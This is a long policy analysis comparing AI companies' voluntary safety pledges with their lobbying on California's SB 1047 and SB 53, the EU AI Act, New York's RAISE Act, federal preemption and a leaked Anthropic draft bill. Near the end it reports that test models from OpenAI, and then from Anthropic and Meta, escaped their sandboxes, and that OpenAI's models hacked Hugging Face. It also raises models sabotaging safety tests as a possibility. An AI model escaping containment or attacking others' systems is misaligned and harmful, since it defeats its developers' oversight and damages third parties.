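A pledge binds the company that made it, so it matters whether lobbying money came from the company or from one of its executives. Anthropic signed the White House commitments and gave $40 million from its own funds, so its pledge and its spending can reasonably be compared. An OpenAI executive who gives personal money to Leading the Future has made no pledge, and OpenAI can say that the gift does not represent its position.

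That defence is only partly convincing. InfluenceMap counts statements by chief executives and chairs as evidence of a company's position, and Leippold and colleagues do the same with executives' donations, though they exclude gifts to super PACs because those are less transparent. A senior executive's large gift to a group that fights AI bills is surely some evidence of what the company wants. But executives at the same company can disagree, and investors such as Andreessen and Horowitz have stakes in many companies. Recording personal gifts separately from company money would keep this evidence without holding the company fully responsible for the gifts.

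### Combining money with positions

Spending is still useful alongside a score such as InfluenceMap's Engagement Intensity, which measures how much a company lobbies. That score counts only activity that analysts can see, while the fees in a lobbying report include the cost of private meetings. A company that spends millions on AI lobbying but publishes almost nothing about its positions would have a low intensity score, and that mismatch would be a good reason to look more closely.

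The most promising approach is to use documents to identify which side a company is on and spending to measure how much it lobbies, as Leippold and colleagues did when they applied InfluenceMap's grades to the lobbying reports. But one grade covers all of a company's climate lobbying, so it may hide that the company supports one bill while paying to defeat another. Nobody has published such grades for AI companies, so their positions have to come from letters, testimony and public statements on particular bills.

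## California's SB 1047 and the pledges AI companies had already made

SB 1047 offers the best early evidence of a pledge-lobbying gap in AI. The bill dealt with many of the same dangers as the White House and Seoul commitments, and several companies that had signed those commitments gave their views on the bill in letters. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator from San Francisco who introduced it in February 2024, thought that signatories who opposed it were working against their own promises. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a press release from his office, quotes him as saying that the bill asked large AI companies "to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risks.

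### What the bill required

Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August 2024. The bill applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, if that training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar limits.

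The bill covered only "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight, and if a person doing the same would have committed a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

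The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and put senior staff in charge of following it. Before release, it had to run the tests and record the results in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

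From 2026, an independent auditor would check each developer every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would sign a yearly statement of compliance. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the state attorney general. Employees could report a dangerous model to the attorney general or the labor commissioner even if their employer had broken no law, and the employer could not retaliate. Operators of large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

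The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. For a first violation, fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million minimum, that is $10 million and $30 million. These fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also claim damages and, even before anyone was harmed, ask a court to order a company to comply.

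### What changed in August

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The March 2024 version would have required developers to reach a "positive safety determination" before they started training, according to CalChamber (2024), a letter from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The July version would have required the protocol to include tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, and would have let the state seek large penalties for a poor protocol even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) objected to both provisions in a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The July version would also have created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance, and required executives to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury.

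The committee amended the bill in mid-August to require developers to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already use in negligence cases. It removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, but gave some of the division's powers to another state agency, which would also house a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

Anthropic's July letter had asked for six main changes. The committee made two of them, dropping a rule on uniform pricing for computing power and making the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care. It partly met Anthropic's requests on penalties before harm and on the Frontier Model Division. The final text still included the checks on computing customers, which Anthropic wanted to remove, and the broad whistleblower protections, which Anthropic wanted to narrow.

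Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This slightly overstates the change, because the amended bill still allowed fines for an imminent threat, as well as court orders.

### Matching the bill to the promises

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed both the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The table pairs each main duty in the final bill with the closest promise in either set.

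| Duty in the final bill | Closest earlier promise | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for critical harms before release | White House: red-teaming by insiders and outsiders, including for biological and cyber risks | Already promised |
| A public safety protocol | Seoul: a public safety framework | Already promised |
| Security against theft of the model | White House: protection of unreleased model weights | Already promised |
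| No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Seoul: no development or deployment if risks stay above the company's thresholds | Promised, but the company was the judge |
| Reports of incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours | White House: sharing information about risks with governments and other companies | Went further |
| Yearly independent audit | Seoul: explaining how outsiders take part in assessing risks | Went further |
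| Signed yearly statement of compliance | Seoul: openness about how the company applies its framework | Went further |
| Fines, damages and court orders | Both sets are voluntary | Went further |
| Ability to shut the model down | None | No counterpart |
| Whistleblower protection | None | No counterpart |
| Checks on computing customers | None | No counterpart |

Wiener's claim was therefore accurate about testing, but the bill imposed many other duties. The day after his press release, two former OpenAI researchers made a broader claim in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders that developers had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements. They saw the main difference as accountability, since the law would make companies show that they were keeping their commitments. Their description is fair for the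 first four rows but too generous for the last three.

Anthropic, which was then withholding its support, made a similar comparison in its July letter. It called the protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, to frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and to those that 16 companies had promised in Seoul.

Even where SB 1047 matched the Seoul commitments, it would have let a court decide whether a risk was unreasonable, rather than leaving each company to choose its own thresholds for intolerable risk. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A company's own safety framework would therefore have become evidence, which would have helped companies that had a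 strong framework and followed it, and hurt those that treated theirs as publicity.

### Leaving it to Congress

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August, after the amendments. It supported the aim of ensuring that companies develop and deploy frontier models safely, but it wanted the federal government to do the regulating. It argued that federal agencies hold the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that states competing for the same few experts would dilute it. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China, and that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

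Wiener replied the same day that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right. OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the state bodies that would enforce them, but its objection was to California being in charge of them.

According to a table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, OpenAI argued that requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation and disadvantage American firms. OpenAI may have made these complaints elsewhere, but neither is in its August letter. The table gives the impression that OpenAI opposed the content of the bill, when the letter was almost entirely about which level of government should regulate AI.

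The argument that Congress, rather than a state, should regulate AI is a serious one. Wiener said that Congress would ideally handle the matter. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed the bill, and OpenAI quoted her. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments include support for state laws, so a company that opposed the bill but wanted Congress to impose the same duties would not be contradicting its pledges.

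In its letter, OpenAI said it backed three bills in Congress. It said the Future of AI Innovation Act would give legislative backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that works on testing, while the CREATE AI Act would widen access to research resources and the NSF AI Education Act would train workers. OpenAI's descriptions of the bills include no requirement that developers test models or publish protocols. Saunders and Kokotajlo called the federal efforts "woefully inadequate" and said OpenAI knew they were no substitute for SB 1047.

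OpenAI also listed its own White House commitments among the federal efforts already under way. That turns their purpose around, because the White House had presented them as a first step towards binding obligations. (The letter also describes OpenAI as having "signed on to" President Biden's executive order on AI. The companies had made their commitments three months before that order, and companies don't sign executive orders.)

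In a letter to Newsom also dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) agreed that catastrophic risks "might be best handled at the federal level" in theory, but did not think California should leave them to the federal government. It feared that Congress would not act in time, since serious misuse of AI could be possible within one to three years. California could meanwhile draw on federal guidance in writing its own rules. The bill also had a clause yielding to any federal law that overrode it, so Congress could still have set a national standard later. This weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, though other states could have passed conflicting laws in the meantime.

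The threat that companies would leave California is the weakest part of OpenAI's case. Wiener answered that the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, so companies that moved away would still have to comply if they did business there. He also pointed out that the industry had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law and had been wrong. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disputed his reading, because the bill did not require a developer to have any connection with California and courts presume that state laws don't apply outside the state. The final definition of a developer doesn't mention California either, so a court would probably have had to decide whether the bill covered companies elsewhere.

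### Keeping a promise and opposing its enforcement

A company can test every model as it promised and still have good reasons not to want a court or state agency judging its tests. Anthropic made this case best in its July letter. The company had written one of the industry's first safety frameworks, and its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months on the text. It still found many ambiguities when it applied the framework to its first product launch. A state agency with no experience building such models might require the wrong things.

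Anthropic proposed that the law instead require every developer of a model costing over $100 million to publish a protocol and be honest about following it, while leaving the content to the company. If weaknesses in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop's maker can't stop a terrorist from using it to plan an attack, but an AI developer can in principle train its system to refuse.

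In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic said that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs" and that complying looked feasible, but added that it was not certain of this. It still worried that the state's rules for auditors could draw audits away from the main safety issues, and that the attorney general could use court orders too freely. It had asked for 15 days to report incidents and regretted that the 72-hour deadline remained. Anthropic never wrote that it supported the bill outright, so its position is better described as cautiously favourable than as support. Silicon Republic nevertheless listed it among the bill's opponents the next day.

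Anthropic wanted the law to require a protocol, and it did not object to testing or to publishing the protocol. Most of its objections concerned enforcement, and others concerned duties that no company had pledged to accept, such as the customer checks. Its lobbying weakened the bill, but there was little or no gap between that lobbying and its own pledges. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes it had asked for but thought its approach constructive.

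OpenAI could have used the same defence, but in its letter it proposed no amendment and described no form of enforcement it would accept. By then the committee had softened enforcement considerably. A company that failed to publish its protocol would face a court order instead of the percentage fines if nobody was hurt and no danger was imminent. OpenAI mentioned several months of contact with Wiener's staff, so it may have suggested changes in private. In public, it backed its promise in general terms but opposed the only bill available that would have enforced it.

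Elon Musk took the opposite side. His company xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, and he wrote on X that California "should probably pass" the bill, though he called it "a tough call". The Future of Life Institute records the post under xAI. Musk was speaking personally, but he ran xAI and the law would have applied to the company, so it is reasonable to read the post as evidence of xAI's position. The post is much less detailed than Anthropic's letters and gives no view on any provision.

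### An investor without a pledge

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in nearly 100 AI companies, made the most detailed legal attack on the bill. It had signed neither set of commitments, so its lobbying contradicted no promise it had made. Its letter of 2 August replied to one in which Wiener (2024) had accused it and the start-up incubator Y Combinator of making "inaccurate, inflammatory statements".

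Changes to the bill weakened several of its points two weeks later. It objected to the perjury clause, which the committee removed. It warned that competitors could obtain audit reports through public records requests, and the final bill exempted the reports. It complained that developers would need a way to shut down models they no longer controlled, and the final definition of a shutdown covered only models that were running and under the developer's control.

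Its claims about start-ups were weaker from the beginning. It noted that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train their models, but the bill's limit applied to the computing cost of a single model. It also counted at least three existing models above the 3 × 10^25 limit, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, but that limit applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Those models were trained from scratch, so their limit was 10^26, more than three times as high.

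The amendments left other objections unresolved. A developer could not know in advance what a court would consider an unreasonable risk, and safety testing had no agreed standards. Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening interstate trade out of proportion to its local benefits. No court ruled on this argument because the bill was vetoed.

### Tests that Meta had promised to run

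Meta came closest to opposing what it had pledged. In a June 2024 letter to Wiener, it said that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kinds of safety testing in the bill, and that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported. Yet eleven months earlier Meta had promised the White House to test its models for dangerous abilities, and in Seoul, a month before the letter, it had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and stay below them. It is hard to see how Meta could have kept the Seoul promise without any way to measure the risk.

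Meta's defence would be that doing its best with immature tests is different from being legally liable for the result. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had similar doubts about the bill. They acknowledged that the August amendments had made it clearer and more flexible, but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct". Anthropic also thought safety testing was young and best practices were still research questions, and it concluded that companies should write their own protocols. The final bill largely took that approach. It required a testing procedure and reasonable care without naming any benchmark to pass, so Meta's complaint applies better to the June text than to the one that reached Newsom.

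Meta's other main objection concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Meta argued that developers would be less likely to release them, for fear of being held responsible for everything others did with the code. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which had made neither set of promises, had similar fears. They supported the goal of responsible AI but wanted changes so that the bill would "not harm the open-source community". This is some evidence that Meta's argument was more than a commercial excuse.

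Someone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards, often cheaply. Under the final bill, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that such modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, unless the modification was large enough to create a new covered model. A developer that sells access through its own servers can cut off a dangerous user, but one that has published its weights can't take them back. The bill would therefore have been a greater burden on open releases, even though the shutdown duty no longer applied to copies outside the developer's control.

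The Seoul commitments have no exception for open models, and a model whose safeguards strangers can remove is an obvious case for applying the thresholds Meta had promised to respect. SB 1047 added liability and would have had someone other than Meta judge compliance. Meta's objection to those additions is mostly about enforcement, but it also objected to testing that it had already agreed to do.

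Google's position is harder to classify. The Markup quotes its claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", which is an objection about the business climate. According to a Future of Life Institute table, Google also warned that requirements like pre-deployment evaluations and state oversight could fragment regulation. If that is accurate, Google was objecting partly to measures it had already pledged to take. But the table misdescribes OpenAI's letter, so it is not enough to establish that Google did this.

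The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about whistleblower protection in their lengthy letters to lawmakers, while Anthropic asked the legislature to narrow it. Neither set of commitments included such protection, and it would have exposed companies to reports by their own staff, so it should have been an easy target if companies had objected only to what went beyond their pledges. One likely reason Google, Meta and Microsoft said little is that whistleblowers were an embarrassing subject that summer. OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise it and keeping equity that could be worth millions of dollars, and it dropped the terms after they became public. Kokotajlo also alleged that an early version of GPT-4 had gone to users in India in 2022 in breach of OpenAI's internal safety procedures. Even if true, this happened before either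 set of public commitments, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke one.

Companies also left some of the opposition to trade groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged Newsom to veto the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce had argued in March, five months before OpenAI did, that safety should be handled at the federal level. These groups had signed no commitments either, so their letters are relevant to the gap between pledges and lobbying only if companies that had signed were dues-paying members.

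### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) criticised the bill mainly for choosing which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI was developing and could keep pace with it.

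Newsom's first criticism is partly right. The state could have lowered the law's computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million limit would still have excluded models that cost less to train, however dangerous they were. Covering those models would have brought in the smaller developers that Andreessen Horowitz and Meta said they wanted to protect. His point about high-risk settings would apply equally to the Seoul commitments, which also select models by how advanced they are and not by where companies use them.

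Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's central argument. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that companies must adopt safety protocols. His veto message therefore gives little support to the companies' claim that a state was the wrong level of government for the bill, and none to the idea that voluntary promises were enough.

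In his veto message, Newsom shared the AI companies' concern about innovation. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he feared curtailing innovation that benefits the public. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry. She may be right, but his published reasons can't show how much the companies' lobbying influenced him. Members of Congress from his own party had also asked him to veto the bill.

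In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while the bill could still be changed. He praised the AI companies' "admirable commitments" but said that voluntary promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". A year later the legislature passed SB 53, his narrower successor to the bill, which required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols.

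## How AI companies' positions differ between laws and change over time

A company's position depends on which government is making the law and when, so a score based on SB 1047 alone would soon have been out of date. OpenAI opposed that California bill in August 2024, but two years later it asked the state to make the bill's successor, SB 53, stricter. After the SB 1047 fight, Anthropic looked like the large developer most open to regulation, but in October 2026 safety advocates were furious about a federal bill it had drafted. Recording only that a company "supports" a bill can also leave out what the company wants the bill to do.

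### Lobbying in Brussels before the pledges

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2022 and 2023 the EU's institutions argued over whether to class general-purpose models as high-risk too. A July 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as lobbying against strict duties for such models. Google argued that the high-risk label would hinder innovation and that the rules should instead apply to the companies that put a model to a particular use. OpenAI argued much the same about models like GPT-4, and also wanted transparency requirements delayed and liability reduced. Meta wanted open-source systems left out. The institute found no lobbying on the Act by Anthropic, or by xAI, which Musk founded only in 2023.

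In the White House commitments of July 2023, Google and OpenAI voluntarily promised to test their models before release, whatever customers later did with them. They had been urging the EU to make others responsible for some of this work. They had a point, because the maker of a general-purpose model can't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to rank job applicants.

Little of this can count as a gap between pledges and lobbying, though, because much of it happened before there was a pledge. A letter against developer testing sent in June 2023 was ordinary lobbying, but the same letter sent that September would have contradicted the sender's pledge. The institute's table gives only years for the EU lobbying, so it doesn't show which lobbying came before the pledges and which came after.

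The final EU AI Act put duties on the makers of the largest general-purpose models, including testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers could sign to show they were complying. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, though Google warned that EU rules could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

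Signing the code was closer to compliance than to support for regulation. The Act already bound the companies that signed, and signing was probably the easiest way to show that they were obeying it. Meta, which did not sign, must also obey the Act and has to prove that it does by other means. The signatures are therefore better evidence of how companies behave under an existing law than of which laws they want.

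| Company | EU AI Act, 2022–23 | EU code, 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Federal preemption, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | Signed | No official position | Against a ban on state laws |
| Google | Against the high-risk label | Signed | Associations opposed it | For |
| Meta | Against strict duties | Refused | Associations opposed it | For |
| OpenAI | Against strict duties | Signed | None found | For |
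| xAI | None found | Signed the safety chapter | None found | None found |

Only Anthropic and xAI avoid a clear "against" in the table, and for xAI that is mostly because the institute found so little.

### New York and the associations

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, later the target of AI super PAC spending, wrote the bill in the Assembly. It required the largest developers to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill overlapped with the Seoul commitments about as much as SB 1047 had.

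Google and Meta had both made those commitments, but the institute's table cites no letter on RAISE from either company. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that includes both companies, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, saying it could hamper innovation and fragment regulation. Tech:NYC, a New York trade group that Meta co-founded, warned that the bill could restrict innovation and conflict with federal policy. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM launched to promote open AI development, sent state leaders a letter opposing the bill's scope.

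The institute describes nearly the same evidence about Meta and Google differently. It says Meta "opposed" the act "through multiple affiliated groups", while Google has "ties" to industry groups that opposed it. Meta's link is somewhat stronger because it helped to found two of the groups. InfluenceMap would treat this as a difference of degree, recording a stronger tie in the Relationship Score, whereas the institute's wording presents only Meta as an opponent of the act.

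Under InfluenceMap's rules, the letters would not affect either company's Organization Score. The companies' silence fits Toenshoff's finding that consumer-facing companies leave unpopular positions to their associations. But Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047 under their own names a year earlier, so they could hardly have expected to keep their views secret. They may have thought the associations' lobbying in New York was enough.

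Anthropic was hard to place for another reason. Its co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X in June 2025 that the company had no official position on the bill, but he also complained that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. An analyst could score that as 0 for the lack of a position or −1 for the complaint. In December 2025, Hochul signed an amended version that was much closer to SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it while asking for a federal law.

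### Preemption with and without a federal law

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The institute lists Anthropic as opposing preemption, and Google, Meta and OpenAI as supporting it.

The companies took these positions on different questions. For Google, Meta and OpenAI, the institute relies mainly on their submissions to a White House consultation on an AI Action Plan, which closed before the ten-year ban appeared. Google wanted a unified national framework, Meta warned that fragmented laws would make compliance difficult, and OpenAI said conflicting state requirements would slow progress. For Anthropic, the evidence concerns the ban itself. Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that states should keep the power to set transparency and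 safety standards, but he thought a federal transparency standard could preempt state laws once it existed.

AI companies can support one national law in place of fifty state laws without contradicting their pledges. Seeking to remove state laws before a national one exists is harder to defend, because the public would be left with only the pledges. The companies had told the White House that their promises would last until regulation on the same issues came into force. OpenAI's submission proposed relief from state bills for companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government, which would have replaced state requirements with another voluntary arrangement.

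In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a compromise bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A week later Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Whether Anthropic keeps to that condition depends on what it counts as rigorous.

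### Outside evaluators in two states

In 2026 the Massachusetts Senate considered requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's headline, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, indicates that the proposal divided the industry. Anthropic is presumably the company in favour, since Amodei wants laws to require testing and audits.

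Before the Illinois legislature passed a bill in May requiring third-party safety audits, both OpenAI and Anthropic openly endorsed it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). OpenAI can therefore hardly object to outside checks in principle, though the evidence above, taken alone, would suggest it does. It may dislike the four-month cycle or some other term of the Massachusetts text.

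OpenAI's White House and Seoul pledges both refer to outside testing or assessment, but neither mentions a regular audit. So OpenAI contradicted neither pledge when it opposed the Massachusetts proposal, and it went further than both when it endorsed the Illinois law. A measure that counts only contradictions would not credit OpenAI for that endorsement.

### Was OpenAI against SB 53?

SB 53 tests the pledges better than SB 1047 does because it requires little that the companies had not already promised. In September 2025, after the legislature passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *What They Are Saying* that it "codifies these voluntary commitments" and named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had made them. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions to protect intellectual property, and report critical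 safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, which neither set of commitments had done. The attorney general can penalise violations, but the law creates no new liability for harm that AI causes.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in early September. It had good reason to, since the bill follows much of the approach Anthropic had proposed in 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. However, the bill is weaker than that proposal on liability.

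Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that pressure from the technology industry weakened the law, which lost provisions on safety and liability. InfluenceMap's test of original intent therefore matters here, because a company that praises the final law may have helped to weaken it.

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom about SB 53, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. It wanted to avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules, and it did not ask for a veto. After Newsom signed SB 53 in late September, OpenAI said it was pleased that the law opened a path towards harmonisation with the federal government. This written position was more limited than the opposition many accounts describe. For example, *OpenAI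 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls SB 53 a law that OpenAI "once opposed".

OpenAI's request was still substantial. Wiener's office pointed out that companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency under the EU's rules, while SB 53 requires them to publish a less detailed version. Public disclosure was the main thing SB 53 added, but if signing the EU code had counted as compliance, OpenAI might have met its California duties without publishing anything there. An agreement with a federal agency would have been an even weaker substitute, because such agreements were voluntary.

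OpenAI's letter therefore looks like a −1 on InfluenceMap's scale, the score for support with major conditions that would weaken a policy. An analyst who thought the EU code was as demanding as SB 53 could defend a 0. It would be wrong to say the letter supported the bill, but "opposed" is too strong. That label implies a −2, which would need evidence that OpenAI tried to stop the bill, and the letter doesn't provide it.

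### After the Hugging Face break-in

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts by their own models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Wiener's office had listed major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model among the incidents developers would have to report, so the law's definitions are evidently much narrower than that summary.

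On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that developers are still training or evaluating, and to require monitoring for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

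This is a change from 2025, when OpenAI was looking for ways to satisfy the law by other means, and from 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed duties before training began. But the new request is narrow. OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That definition covers what happened to Hugging Face, but it would not obviously cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety tests or escaped without breaking into anyone else's systems.

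OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the request. Its own incident had already embarrassed it, and a reporting rule would make its competitors disclose theirs. These reasons don't make the request insincere, and it is good for a company to learn from an accident. But the timing makes it hard to know whether OpenAI would have asked for the change without the accident.

An analyst scoring a company has to decide how much its old position still matters. Suppose the analyst gives the 2025 letter −1 and the 2026 request +2, and converts them to the 0 to 100 scale that InfluenceMap's cut-offs imply. OpenAI's score on SB 53 would have been 25 in July 2026. A month later it would have been 62.5 if the two items counted equally, or 81 if the newer one counted three times as much. One press release could move the company from "opposed" to "broad support", depending on the weights the analyst chooses.

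A company's pledge and its lobbying must also be from the same time to show a gap between them. In August 2025, OpenAI had a promise in place to publish a safety framework and was asking for a way around a state law requiring the same thing. Its 2026 request doesn't change that, but it is relevant to what OpenAI is likely to do next. Averaging its positions from 2025 and 2026 would not accurately describe its position in either year.

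Anthropic has also changed what it asks for. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips because little else had seemed possible. He wrote that the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, had then made the risks "undeniable". By this account, Anthropic supported modest laws in 2025 because it thought little else could pass, and a score based on that support would have underestimated how much regulation it wanted. Any company could give the same explanation for supporting a weak bill.

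The pledges change too. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they have begun work and that a White House accord has since urged similar steps across the industry. Measuring Anthropic's lobbying against its 2023 promises would therefore apply an easier standard than the company now sets itself.

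### Helping to write the law

A company that wants a weaker law can help write it instead of opposing it. In September 2026, NPR reported that Google was helping states write safety laws for AI chatbots while pushing for loopholes. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found that technology companies were trying to word the rules to exempt some of their key products.

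Some exemptions are sensible, such as excluding an airline's customer service assistant from a law written for chatbots that act as companions to teenagers. But an exemption can also remove the products that most people use, leaving the law with little effect. An analyst who recorded only that Google took part and favoured a law would give it a score of +1 or +2. Accounting for the exemptions could lower the score to −1, because the company attached conditions that weaken the policy. The analyst would need the proposed wording, which companies often give to legislators privately.

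Google's pledges only loosely match these laws. The Seoul commitments concern severe risks from the most advanced models, so they are of little use here. The White House commitments include a general promise to protect children, under societal risks, but don't define protection. Google could therefore ask for a broad exemption without breaking any specific promise, which makes its conduct better evidence about its lobbying than about a gap between its lobbying and its pledges.

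### The bill Anthropic drafted

The best-documented case of a company drafting legislation is a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to lawmakers. Politico published a leaked copy of the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each lab and its frontier models. The labs could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds named in the draft bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than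 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft bill would override some state laws.

Anthropic's usual allies reacted harshly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and thought that Anthropic's business interests had won out over its concern for safety. He also feared that passing a weak bill now would prevent a stronger one later.

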